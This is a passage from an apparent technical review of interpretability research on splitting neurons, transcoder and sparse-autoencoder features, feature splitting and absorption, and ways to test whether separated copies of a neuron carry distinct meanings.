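Much of this improvement would occur without further training. Suppose two inputs have the same weight to every neuron, and their weight vectors are perpendicular to those of all other inputs, so each has a capacity of ½. Randomly splitting each neuron into two sub-neurons separates the two inputs in about half of the neurons. This halves the dot product between their vectors but leaves their lengths unchanged, so each capacity rises to 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. The average cosine similarity between neurons also falls by about half. These measures therefore partly reflect the weights being spread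 over more neurons, which the split does by design.

A more direct test has a similar problem. Kong and colleagues grouped the inputs by their weights and compared the groups with the true clauses. After an informed split, the groups matched the clauses better than without one, and fewer connections served more than one clause. But the informed split had kept each clause together, so the test partly recovered information that the researchers had supplied.

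Kong and colleagues also ran a control in which sub-neurons had the same number of weights but could share inputs. On CIFAR-100 with four original neurons, the control reached 51.0%, compared with 50.9% for the ordinary random split and 32.7% without a split, so avoiding shared inputs added nothing in this narrowest network. With 32 original neurons, the control reached 76.0%, slightly below the unsplit network's 76.4%, while the ordinary random split reached 77.1%. They conclude that separating the inputs reduces collisions and so improves accuracy. But the control also loses information, because when two sub-neurons each keep a random half of the weights, about a quarter of the original weights end up in neither.

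All these gains shrink as networks get wider, and Kong and colleagues tested only small classifiers. They present the method as a way to study interference and their interpretability analyses as preliminary.

### Splitting before the nonlinearity

Dividing a neuron's incoming weights does not change the function if we add the parts before the nonlinearity. In the earlier example, on the input (1, 1), the part with weight 2 contributes 2 and the part with weight −1 contributes −1. ReLU then acts on their sum, 1, as it did before the split.

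In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) used this to split units of image models. For each unit, they collected the image regions that activated it most strongly and calculated how much each input contributed. They grouped regions with similar contributions and made one subunit for each group. If an input mattered clearly more to some groups than to the rest, the subunits for those groups shared its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits shared it equally. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar method that needs class labels, as well as a third channel that corrects the sum of the two new ones.

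In the image model DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues scored how similar a unit's top 100 images were in the model's own representation. The average score rose from 36 for the original units to 65 for the subunits, where 100 means identical. A transcoder with the same number of units as the split layer scored 36. Short descriptions also predicted the subunits' activity better across all test images, with an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.10. The model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

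These tests used images that played no part in choosing the splits, so they are some evidence that the subunits have separate meanings. The unchanged accuracy is not, because any division of the weights, even a random one, would preserve the function. The subunits show which groups of inputs can activate a neuron, but they don't do separate computations, since the only nonlinearity acts on their sum. A transcoder feature must also have its own rule for when it is active.

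### Specialising copies by pruning

One can also copy a whole layer and give each copy different inputs, instead of dividing the weights. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* to study which neurons are hardest to prune, meaning that deleting some of their weights does the most damage.

Over many inputs, most neurons' outputs before the nonlinearity roughly follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, but a few neurons' outputs don't. The difference can be measured by rescaling each neuron's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 and calculating their Wasserstein distance to a standard Gaussian. In one dimension, this distance is the average gap between values of the same rank in the two distributions. In Llama-2-7B, an ordinary neuron had a distance of 0.05, and an unusual one had 0.52.

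Sawmya and colleagues call the most extreme cases Wasserstein neurons and consider them highly entangled, because they tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. In Llama-3-8B, pruning the 3% of neurons with the largest distances reduced the model's performance far more than pruning a random 3%.

Sparse Expansion sorts a layer's inputs into 16 clusters and makes a copy of the layer for each. It then prunes each copy, deleting weights so that the copy's outputs on its own cluster change as little as possible. It doesn't retrain the copies, so they differ only in which weights remain and how the pruning method adjusts them.

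In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, Sawmya and colleagues measured each neuron's distance from a Gaussian within each cluster and averaged the results. This average was lower than the original distance for 68% of neurons, with a median decrease of 19%. It was lower for 98% of Wasserstein neurons, here the 10% with the largest original distances, with a median decrease of 42%. Their other measure of entanglement, how far apart a neuron sends similar inputs, fell by a median of only 2% for all neurons and 9% for Wasserstein neurons.

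Random groups of inputs would have nearly the same distribution of outputs as the whole dataset, so they wouldn't produce such a decrease alone. The clusters therefore probably separate inputs that the neuron treats differently. However, some of the decrease may come from pruning, because Sawmya and colleagues found that a neuron's outputs become more Gaussian as it loses weights.

It is also unclear whether a large Wasserstein distance indicates several meanings. A neuron that is on for one kind of input, which makes up 5% of the data, and off otherwise would have a distance of about 0.82 despite having a single meaning. A neuron that adds up many weak, unrelated signals could have an almost perfectly Gaussian output. The results show that copies of a neuron can specialise in different inputs and that this makes pruning less harmful, but they don't show that each copy represents a different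 concept.

### Neurons that specialise during training

Neurons can also specialise without anyone assigning inputs to them. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary MLPs on data from 25 clusters without labelling which cluster each input came from. Each cluster had its own centre and its own direction that determined the correct output. A network therefore had to learn both to identify an input's cluster and to use the direction that mattered there.

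They called a neuron specialised if its incoming weights lay mostly in the plane formed by one cluster's centre and its predictive direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. They called a specialised neuron monosemantic if most of its activity came from that cluster, and used more than half of its total squared activation as the cutoff. The networks had 4,096 neurons, but many contributed almost nothing:

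| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, share of active | Monosemantic, share of specialised | Both, share of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

Randomly oriented weights would have produced almost no specialised neurons, so training clearly found the clusters. Still, most active neurons in every network failed at least one of the two tests.

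A neuron whose weights lie entirely along one cluster's predictive direction counts as perfectly specialised. But inputs from all the other clusters vary along that direction too, so the neuron is active on about half of them. Only weights towards the cluster's centre, together with a suitable bias, can restrict it to one cluster. Comparing a unit's weights with a known direction therefore doesn't show that the unit has one meaning.

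Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that specialisation happens in a simplified setting with ReLU neurons, unlimited data and very small initial weights. Early in training, each neuron turns towards the plane of a single cluster. The cluster depends only on the neuron's random initial direction, and all clusters are equally likely. For K clusters, K ln(K/η) neurons are enough to cover them all with probability at least 1 − η. For example, 156 neurons are enough to cover 25 clusters with at least 95% probability.

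In this setting, the data determine where neurons can end up, and which neuron goes where depends on the noise. Two near-copies would usually turn towards the same cluster, because they start in almost the same direction. But if the original neuron is balanced between several clusters, small noise could send its copies to different clusters that exist in the data, because the proof shows that such a balance is unstable. Splitting a polysemantic neuron would ideally have this result.

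The proof relies on conditions that a copied transcoder doesn't meet. It assumes that the network's output starts at zero, so the initial error is large and depends on the true targets, but a transcoder copied exactly from its layer starts with no error. The proof also assumes that the data form distinct clusters, whereas a language model's activations may vary continuously, with no distinct clusters for the copies to move toward.

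### Does an inherited representation survive training?

Even if copies do separate, they may keep traces of the network they came from. A researcher tested this informally with small transformers that play Domineering, a board game in which one player places vertical dominoes and the other horizontal ones. The researcher trained one transformer to evaluate positions, choose moves, and predict how many more vertical than horizontal moves were legal in each of 16 regions of the board.

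The researcher then copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one, where the new neurons and attention heads started with outgoing weights of zero. The larger network trained on the game without the extra task. Afterwards, a linear function of the third layer's activations explained about 33% of the variance in the regional move counts, compared with 28% in large networks trained from random weights. Large networks that started from a small one trained without the extra task scored lower than those trained from random weights, so the advantage didn't come just from starting with a trained network.

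The experiment used three random seeds, and the gap shrank throughout training. The researcher couldn't tell whether it would disappear, because an exponential curve predicted a lasting gap, but a power law matched the data about as well and was compatible with no lasting gap. The researcher guessed that slightly more than four percentage points would remain, but couldn't rule out that this gap was only left over from the starting weights. The experiment didn't test whether the larger network used the inherited information to play.

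## Are the extra features of a larger dictionary new, finer or arbitrary?

Researchers usually train a large SAE from random weights, so it isn't an exact expansion of a smaller one. But if both are trained on the same layer, we can treat the large SAE as a widened version of the small one. Some of its extra features represent things the small SAE missed, and others are narrower versions of features the small SAE already had. Which narrower versions appear depends on the training objective and, in many SAEs, on the random seed.

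### Moving features between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes by moving features from one to another, a method called stitching. The eight SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 features and were trained on the token vectors at one layer of GPT-2 small.

Stitching starts by comparing each decoder direction in the larger SAE with every decoder direction in the smaller one. If the highest cosine similarity is below 0.7, Leask and colleagues call the feature novel. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction feature, because the smaller SAE already has a similar direction.

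Leask and colleagues then add the novel features to the smaller SAE one at a time. Adding the reconstruction features too would represent the same information twice, so they link each one to all the similar features in the smaller SAE and swap each linked group as a whole. Adding novel features raises L0, while swapping usually lowers it, because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active features. After all the additions and swaps, the smaller SAE has become the larger one.

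Of the features in a 1,536-feature SAE, 657 (43%) were novel relative to a 768-feature SAE, and adding them to the smaller SAE lowered its squared error by almost 10%. One novel feature was active on the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on inputs that activated the new feature, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. Only 6% of features lacked a match between two SAEs of equal size, so most of the 43% came from the extra width rather than chance differences between training runs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the share of novel features after a doubling at about a third.

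The proportions depend on the threshold. For two public SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.4 separated the two groups better than 0.7.

Decoder similarity also can't show whether a finer feature is meaningful. When two features divide a round cloud of outputs along an arbitrary line, as in the earlier example, each new decoder has a similarity of 0.99 to the original, so stitching would class both as reconstruction features. Stitching would also count an equal mixture of three perpendicular features as novel, even if the smaller SAE had all three, because the mixture's similarity to each is only 0.58.

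### Features made of other features

Some reconstruction features resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, which suggests they were combinations. Training for sparsity favours combinations when properties occur together. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine features, one for each pairing such as blue square, can do it with one. The nine-feature description is sparser even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

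Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They gave it the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE, and it learned 2,304 meta-features, about four of which were active for each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

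These decompositions carry information about the features. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of the Einstein feature isn't a combination of these parts. A dictionary trained for sparsity would also find some sparse approximation to almost any set of vectors.

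A comparison with smaller SAEs gives stronger evidence. The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which had learned from the network's activations rather than from another SAE's decoders. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. The large SAE's features are therefore partly combinations of features that a smaller SAE also learns.

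The smaller SAE misses things, so this doesn't make its features the true units. Shi and colleagues also describe hedging, an error specific to narrow dictionaries, in which a dictionary with too few features merges correlated ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

### Feature absorption

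In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a general one. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three in a larger SAE. One was active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text.

In feature absorption, the general feature remains but is no longer active on some of the words it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model that writes children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", because a separate feature represented that name instead. Someone who looked only at the general feature might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

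The L1 penalty alone can produce this gap. Suppose that on "Lily" the general feature and the Lily feature contribute perpendicular vectors of length 1. As before, one feature that writes their sum has a penalty of √2 instead of 2. Every input that needs the Lily feature also needs the general one, so the Lily feature can write both parts while the general feature stays inactive.

Dorrell proves a general version of this. In an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no feature is active only when another feature is active. A dictionary therefore can't stably contain both a general feature that is active on all its examples and a feature for one type of those examples, even if the network represents both. So splitting and absorption aren't evidence that the network lacks the general concept. Features for mutually exclusive categories can be stable, and so can features whose range of values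 doesn't change when another feature is off.

The proof concerns an ideal dictionary whose activations can take any values. A real encoder has to detect "female but not Lily" with one direction and a threshold, which may be impossible for some exceptions.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the objective so that absorption no longer pays. Bussmann and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once:

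loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. For Gemma 2 2B they used m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They controlled sparsity with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number on each input.

Suppose the female-word feature is among the first 2,048 and the Lily feature comes later. With the lengths used above, the smallest dictionary, which lacks the Lily feature, reconstructs "Lily" with a squared error of 1 if the general feature is active and 2 if it is inactive. The full dictionary can reconstruct "Lily" perfectly either way, so the total loss now rises by 1 when the general feature fails to activate. General features tend to end up early in the order, where they have to reconstruct inputs without the later features, which add detail.

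Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a feature could be present only if its parent was. An ordinary SAE left out a parent feature whenever one of its children was active. The features the Matryoshka SAE learned nearly matched the true ones.

The test for absorption on Gemma used the first letters of words. A linear classifier detected the letter from the model's activations, and a word counted as absorbed if the SAE's features for that letter were inactive and a feature for the specific word was active instead. With 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE. The ordinary SAE needed about three features to represent each first letter, compared with one for the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and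 took about 50% longer to train. Matryoshka SAEs also kept or improved most of their test scores as they grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, while the scores of other designs often got worse.

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption are artifacts of the usual training objective. Their results support this for first letters, since the same activations can be described with gaps in almost half the relevant cases or with hardly any, at nearly the same error. But nested training also favors a particular structure, a hierarchy from general to specific. That structure was correct for the synthetic data because Bussmann and colleagues had built it into the data.

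### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

A second training run is as useful a test for SAEs as for transcoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the initial weights.

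Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

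Many of the unmatched features had clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The algorithm paired it with a feature in the other SAE that had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and was active on fragments inside longer words. A researcher with only one of these SAEs would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

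The share of matching features fell as the dictionary grew and as k increased, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty matched better than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the loss. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because it gets worse with longer training while agreement between seeds improves.

These results seem to conflict with the 94% agreement that Leask and colleagues found between SAEs of equal size. But they compared only decoders, allowed several features to share a match, and used a different model and layer. Their SAEs also used a sparsity penalty instead of the TopK rule, which makes a large difference.

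### How much of the seed dependence matters

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this more finely with 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 features, all for the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared several kinds of SAE:

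| Kind of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gave by far the most reproducible features but reconstructed noticeably worse. JumpReLU reconstructed almost as well as TopK and had about a third as many unstable features, which fits the higher recurrence that Shabalin and Piotrowski saw in JumpReLU transcoders. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the main TopK setting, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

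Stability also helps to check descriptions of features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automated tests could still rate the features as highly interpretable.

Unstable features mattered little for the trained model's behaviour. Switching off a group of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases.

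Even so, these features weren't pure noise, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE occupied roughly the same part of the activation space as those of another, though the individual directions differed. They reproduced this in synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always recovered the other 80, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. The same ambiguity arises when four copies of a neuron separate in a plane.

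In GPT-2, however, the shared region is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features fill about 60% of the space and the stable ones 80%. Finding the unstable features in the same region twice is therefore much less informative than finding them in the same plane twice would be.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, built a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary SAE, so a dictionary can reconstruct well without most of its unstable features. During this training, some features drifted towards less stable directions, which suggests those directions reduce reconstruction error a little.

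### Evidence that splitting is a by-product of training

Dorrell's proof and the Matryoshka results both suggest that the training objective causes splitting. Makelov and colleagues' example also suggests this, since their SAEs divided a two-valued attribute into ten or more groups of sentences, and the groups had no clear meaning.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests the effect of width on a successor to SPD, the method that splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Given between half and four times its usual number of pieces, the successor always used between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. In transcoders for the same model, the number of features in use grew from about 4,000 to 32,000, almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A further analysis indicated that these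 transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

The difference arises because the method, unlike a transcoder, requires that any piece it marks as unimportant on an input be removable there, fully or partly, together with any other unimportant pieces. Suppose the method replaced one piece with ten narrow ones that could each do the whole job, and marked only one as important on a given input. Training would test the model with the other nine partly switched on. If all nine were half on and responded to that input, the output would be 5.5 times the correct size. In a transcoder, a narrow feature can take over without such a test because the other features are inactive.

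The stable count shows that splitting doesn't have to continue indefinitely, but these pieces still may not be the network's real parts. The decomposition is imperfect. When the unimportant pieces were switched partly on at random, the model did only as well as the original had after 27% of its training. The strength of the sparsity penalties probably also affects how many pieces the method uses.

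### Evidence that splitting reflects groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, argue that splitting can reflect how the network combines its neurons. They collected the neuron activations of an MLP layer in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

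Each column of Z assigns weights to a group of neurons, and Y contains each group's strength on each token. The strengths can't be negative, and each group keeps only its largest weights, usually those for 1% of the neurons. Unlike an SAE feature, each group is defined directly in terms of the network's own neurons.

Shafran and colleagues then applied the same method to the groups, allowing fewer groups each time. In GPT-2 small, on sentences about dates and times, groups for individual days merged into groups for the weekend and the middle of the week, and then into a single group for days in general. This merging is the reverse of feature splitting. The groups for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own.

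Shafran and colleagues amplified each kind of neuron in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's logits, the scores from which it computes next-token probabilities. Amplifying the shared core raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. If an SAE feature for days of the week split into one for each day, the split would match a distinction among the network's own neurons.

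Shafran and colleagues also tested how general this is on 873 sentences about objects and their parts. For each broad group, they took the tokens that its narrower groups promoted most and measured what share the broad group also promoted. The share was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B and 37% in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen groups. This comparison is less convincing than the weekday intervention because the method expresses each narrow group as a sum of broader ones. Related groups therefore share neurons by construction, which makes random groups a weak baseline.

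The merging also comes partly from the method, since each round allows fewer groups than the last. Shafran and colleagues compared their groups with SAEs on detecting concepts and steering the model's output, but not on how features split, so SAE features may split quite differently from the neuron groups. Their main comparisons also used fewer than 500 groups at a time, far below the sizes at which SAE features split most.

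### Do larger dictionaries separate things the model keeps apart?

A study of unlearning gives indirect evidence that some finer features are useful. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four models facts about fictional authors, then tried to suppress the models' knowledge of one author at a time by weakening the SAE features that were more active on that author than on the others. They measured how selective the forgetting was by dividing the increase in loss on that author by the increase on the others.

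As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 features, the ratio rose from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.3 to 2.0. The added features therefore helped separate one author from another in the larger models. Arbitrary features could have the same effect, because any narrow feature is less likely to be active on two different authors. Hatua and colleagues also kept the same L1 setting at every dictionary size, so the number of active features may have changed too.

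The two explanations of splitting account for different observations. Neuron groups explain why the narrower features for related concepts have a common part and can have different effects on the output. They don't explain gaps such as the missing "Lily", or why the amount of splitting changes so much with the objective when the network stays the same. They also don't directly explain the attribute that Makelov and colleagues studied, which was in an attention head, not an MLP layer. The training objective explains all three, but not why amplifying particular neurons makes GPT-2 favour Thursday over Friday. Both explanations can be right for weekdays. The network distinguishes the days and also represents what they have in common, and the objective determines whether a dictionary has a feature for weekdays, seven features for the days, or both.

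## How can one test whether separated copies mean different things?

The usual checks on a transcoder feature are whether it matches a neuron and whether it reappears in a second training run. A transcoder that starts from copies of neurons can pass both without having learned anything, so a useful test has to compare copies of the same neuron with one another.

### Agreement inherited from the starting point

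In neuron initialization, Shabalin and Piotrowski add "10% Gaussian noise" to each neuron's direction but don't say what the 10% is relative to. The earlier estimate that two copies start with a cosine similarity of 0.99, or 1/(1 + 0.1²), assumes that the noise vector is a tenth as long as the neuron's direction.

Alternatively, they might have scaled each direction to length one and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry. In 2,560 dimensions, that noise would be about five times as long as the direction, and copies would start with a similarity of only 0.19 to their source. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that 92% of encoders ended above 0.5, since features don't move far in training.

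With 262,144 features and 20,480 signed neurons, two runs with different seeds will both have copies of practically every signed neuron, and these copies also start with a similarity of 0.99 to each other. If each run then turns its copy in an unrelated direction, the similarity between the two copies is the product of their similarities to the source. Each copy's similarity to the source can therefore fall to 0.84, a turn of 33 degrees, before the pair drops below the recurrence threshold of 0.7. Until then, the feature would count as recurring even though the runs had changed the neuron in completely different ways.

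When Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neuron initialization across widths, they used an even looser criterion: the average of the encoder and decoder similarities had to exceed 0.7. If the encoder similarity is 0.99, the decoder similarity only has to exceed 0.41. Although the decoders start at zero and inherit nothing directly, features with nearly the same encoder are active on nearly the same inputs, so their decoders first grow in nearly the same direction.

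It is fairer to subtract the source's direction from each encoder and compare the remainders. If two copies each have a similarity of 0.9 to their source, their similarity to each other is 0.81 when the remainders are perpendicular and 1 when the remainders are identical. Both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7, but the runs agreed on a change only in the second case. The remainders still include leftover noise along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, so comparing which inputs activate the copies is safer than comparing their weights.

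### Do the copies respond to different inputs?

Copies of a neuron can have nearly identical weights and still be active on different inputs. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (1, 1), pictures of dogs produce the input (3, 0), and pictures of mazes produce (0, 3). Two copies with weights (1.05, 0.95) and (0.95, 1.05) have a cosine similarity of 0.995. With no limit on the number of active features, both copies are active on every picture. If TopK allows only one of them to be active at a time, the first is active only on dogs and the second only on mazes.

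Shabalin and Piotrowski list three conditions for a set of features to divide up a neuron's activity. Each feature should be active only when the neuron is, the features should together cover all the neuron's activity, and only one should be active at a time. They report measurements for the first condition. In an ordinary transcoder with 32 active features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron closest to an active feature was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was among those 128 neurons 77% of the time, which suggests that many features depend on a combination of neurons.

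One neuron in this layer is active on "red", "transparent", "display" and "visibility". In a randomly initialized transcoder, four features had this neuron as their closest match and were active on more than 50 of the neuron's 4,096 strongest inputs. One covered transparency and fairness in communication, one covered appearance and visibility, and two were about "red". The decoders of the two "red" features were close to mixtures of this neuron and one that responds to colours in general. The two neurons overlap on "red", though neither is specific to it. So features tied to one neuron can differ clearly in meaning or be hard to tell apart.

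In another case, two features in a public transcoder followed the same neuron, which tracks a character's position in a line of text. Their encoders had similarities of 0.70 and 0.68 to the neuron. The features responded most strongly at slightly different positions, so they would pass a test for responding to different inputs. But positions form a continuous range, which any number of overlapping features could cover.

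Copies can also differ only in their thresholds. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that, in a Llama model, different concepts tend to activate a neuron in different ranges, with limited overlap. A copy with a high threshold would then respond only to the concept with the strongest activations, while a copy with a low threshold would respond to several. A researcher who looked only at the examples that activate each copy most strongly would miss the difference.

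### Sorting the inputs of one neuron

To test whether such groups of inputs are recognisable, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 50 neurons at random from layer 22. For each neuron, they took up to 4,096 inputs on which it was strongly active and grouped them by which of the features closest to the neuron was most active. For comparison, they also grouped the inputs using only the activations of the layer's other neurons, with k-means, which sorts vectors around a chosen number of centres, here 16.

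They then gave a language model the same sorting task as in their earlier comparison of neurons and features, but replaced the two units with two groups of one neuron's inputs. In a harder version, they showed the model the strongest examples of the four other neurons most closely associated with each group, instead of examples from the group itself.

The comparison included two new training methods that tie features to neurons. The first, the Neuron Feature Transcoder, assigns 16 features to each signed neuron and lets them be active only when that neuron is among the layer's most active. It also adds a learned multiple of the neuron's direction to each encoder. The second, Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss, starts from neuron initialization and trains each feature's encoder and decoder to be close to weighted sums of the same four neurons.

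| How the inputs were grouped | Closest neuron active | One of the next three active | Sorted correctly from the group's examples | Sorted correctly from other neurons' examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcoder | 64% | 77% | 93.7% | 73.1% |
| Neuron initialization | 66% | 70% | 91.8% | 62.9% |
| Neuron Feature Transcoder | 100% | 66% | 91.8% | 59.8% |
| Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss | 71% | 57% | 92.7% | 65.7% |
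| Public Gemma Scope transcoder | 63% | 75% | 87.0% | 69.4% |
| k-means | – | – | 93.3% | 76.4% |

The scores in the last two columns are above the 50% that guessing would give, so the inputs of a typical neuron fall into recognisable groups. But the test hardly distinguishes one way of grouping from another. K-means, which uses no transcoder, does as well as the best transcoder. The language model was also given each group's strongest examples, and groups with fewer than 15 examples were left out. It therefore rarely had to judge inputs near a boundary, so pieces of a continuous range might well pass too.

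In the harder version, the methods that tie features to neurons did worse than ordinary training, with standard errors of about three percentage points. K-means had an advantage because its groups were defined by which other neurons were active. The ordinary transcoder came close to k-means without that advantage.

Both new methods also raised the reconstruction error. FVU was 0.195 for the ordinary transcoder, 0.221 for the Neuron Feature Transcoder and 0.213 for Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss. KL fell from 1.29 to 1.15 with the first method and rose to 1.38 with the second. The share of features matching a neuron on both sides at a threshold of 0.6 reached 44% with the first and 67% with the second, but both methods build in this alignment, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

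*NeuronScope* (2026) also groups the text that activates a neuron and finds three patterns for one neuron in the fifth layer of a Llama model. It groups the text by meaning, using a separate OpenAI model, so Llama itself may not distinguish between the three patterns.

### Dividing a neuron by the circuits that feed it

The examples that activate a neuron can also be grouped by how the network produced the activation. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) does this, assuming that each meaning of a neuron has its own circuit in the earlier layers. In the example above, the neuron's activation is 3 for both dogs and mazes, but its two inputs contribute (3, 0) for dogs and (0, 3) for mazes, which separates the two groups.

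Dreyer and colleagues applied this to ResNets, a family of image classifiers. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly. For each image, they multiplied the activation of each neuron in the layer below by its gradient to estimate how much that neuron contributed. They then used k-means to group the images into two clusters based on these contributions. Each cluster became a "virtual" neuron. The network doesn't change, and a new image is assigned to the virtual neuron whose cluster centre is closest.

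One neuron separated into printed letters and orcas, and another into lipstick and boars. To measure how well such splits worked across neurons, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP. Crops were more alike within their clusters, and less alike between them, than in clusters based on the layer's activations. The result held for two to five clusters and for three network sizes. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons improved markedly when split in two. K-means always returns the requested number of clusters, so it also splits neurons with a single meaning.

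One ResNet-50 neuron seems to detect triangular shapes, whether in toy windmills or in dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, although the neuron apparently responds to the same feature in both. A language model that sorts examples by topic could likewise find two meanings in a neuron that has only one.

In a transcoder, one can check whether inputs activate two copies through different earlier units. If the earlier units are the same, the copies probably split a single computation between them.

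### Does the division beat a random one?

Dreyer and colleagues compared their method with other ways of clustering, but not with a random division. Bağcı and colleagues did so for DUNE, which also divides neurons by the contributions of the layer below. Dividing each neuron's weights into random groups produced subunits that were substantially worse on all three measures of how clear their meanings were. In the classifiers of Kong and colleagues, random splits often improved accuracy as much as informed ones, so measures of meaning can reveal a difference that accuracy doesn't.

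A random division of the weights is a weak control because it scatters related inputs. A stricter control for copies would split the neuron's inputs along a random direction into groups of the same sizes as the learned ones. Each group would then contain similar inputs, so the learned division would do better only if it followed a real boundary.

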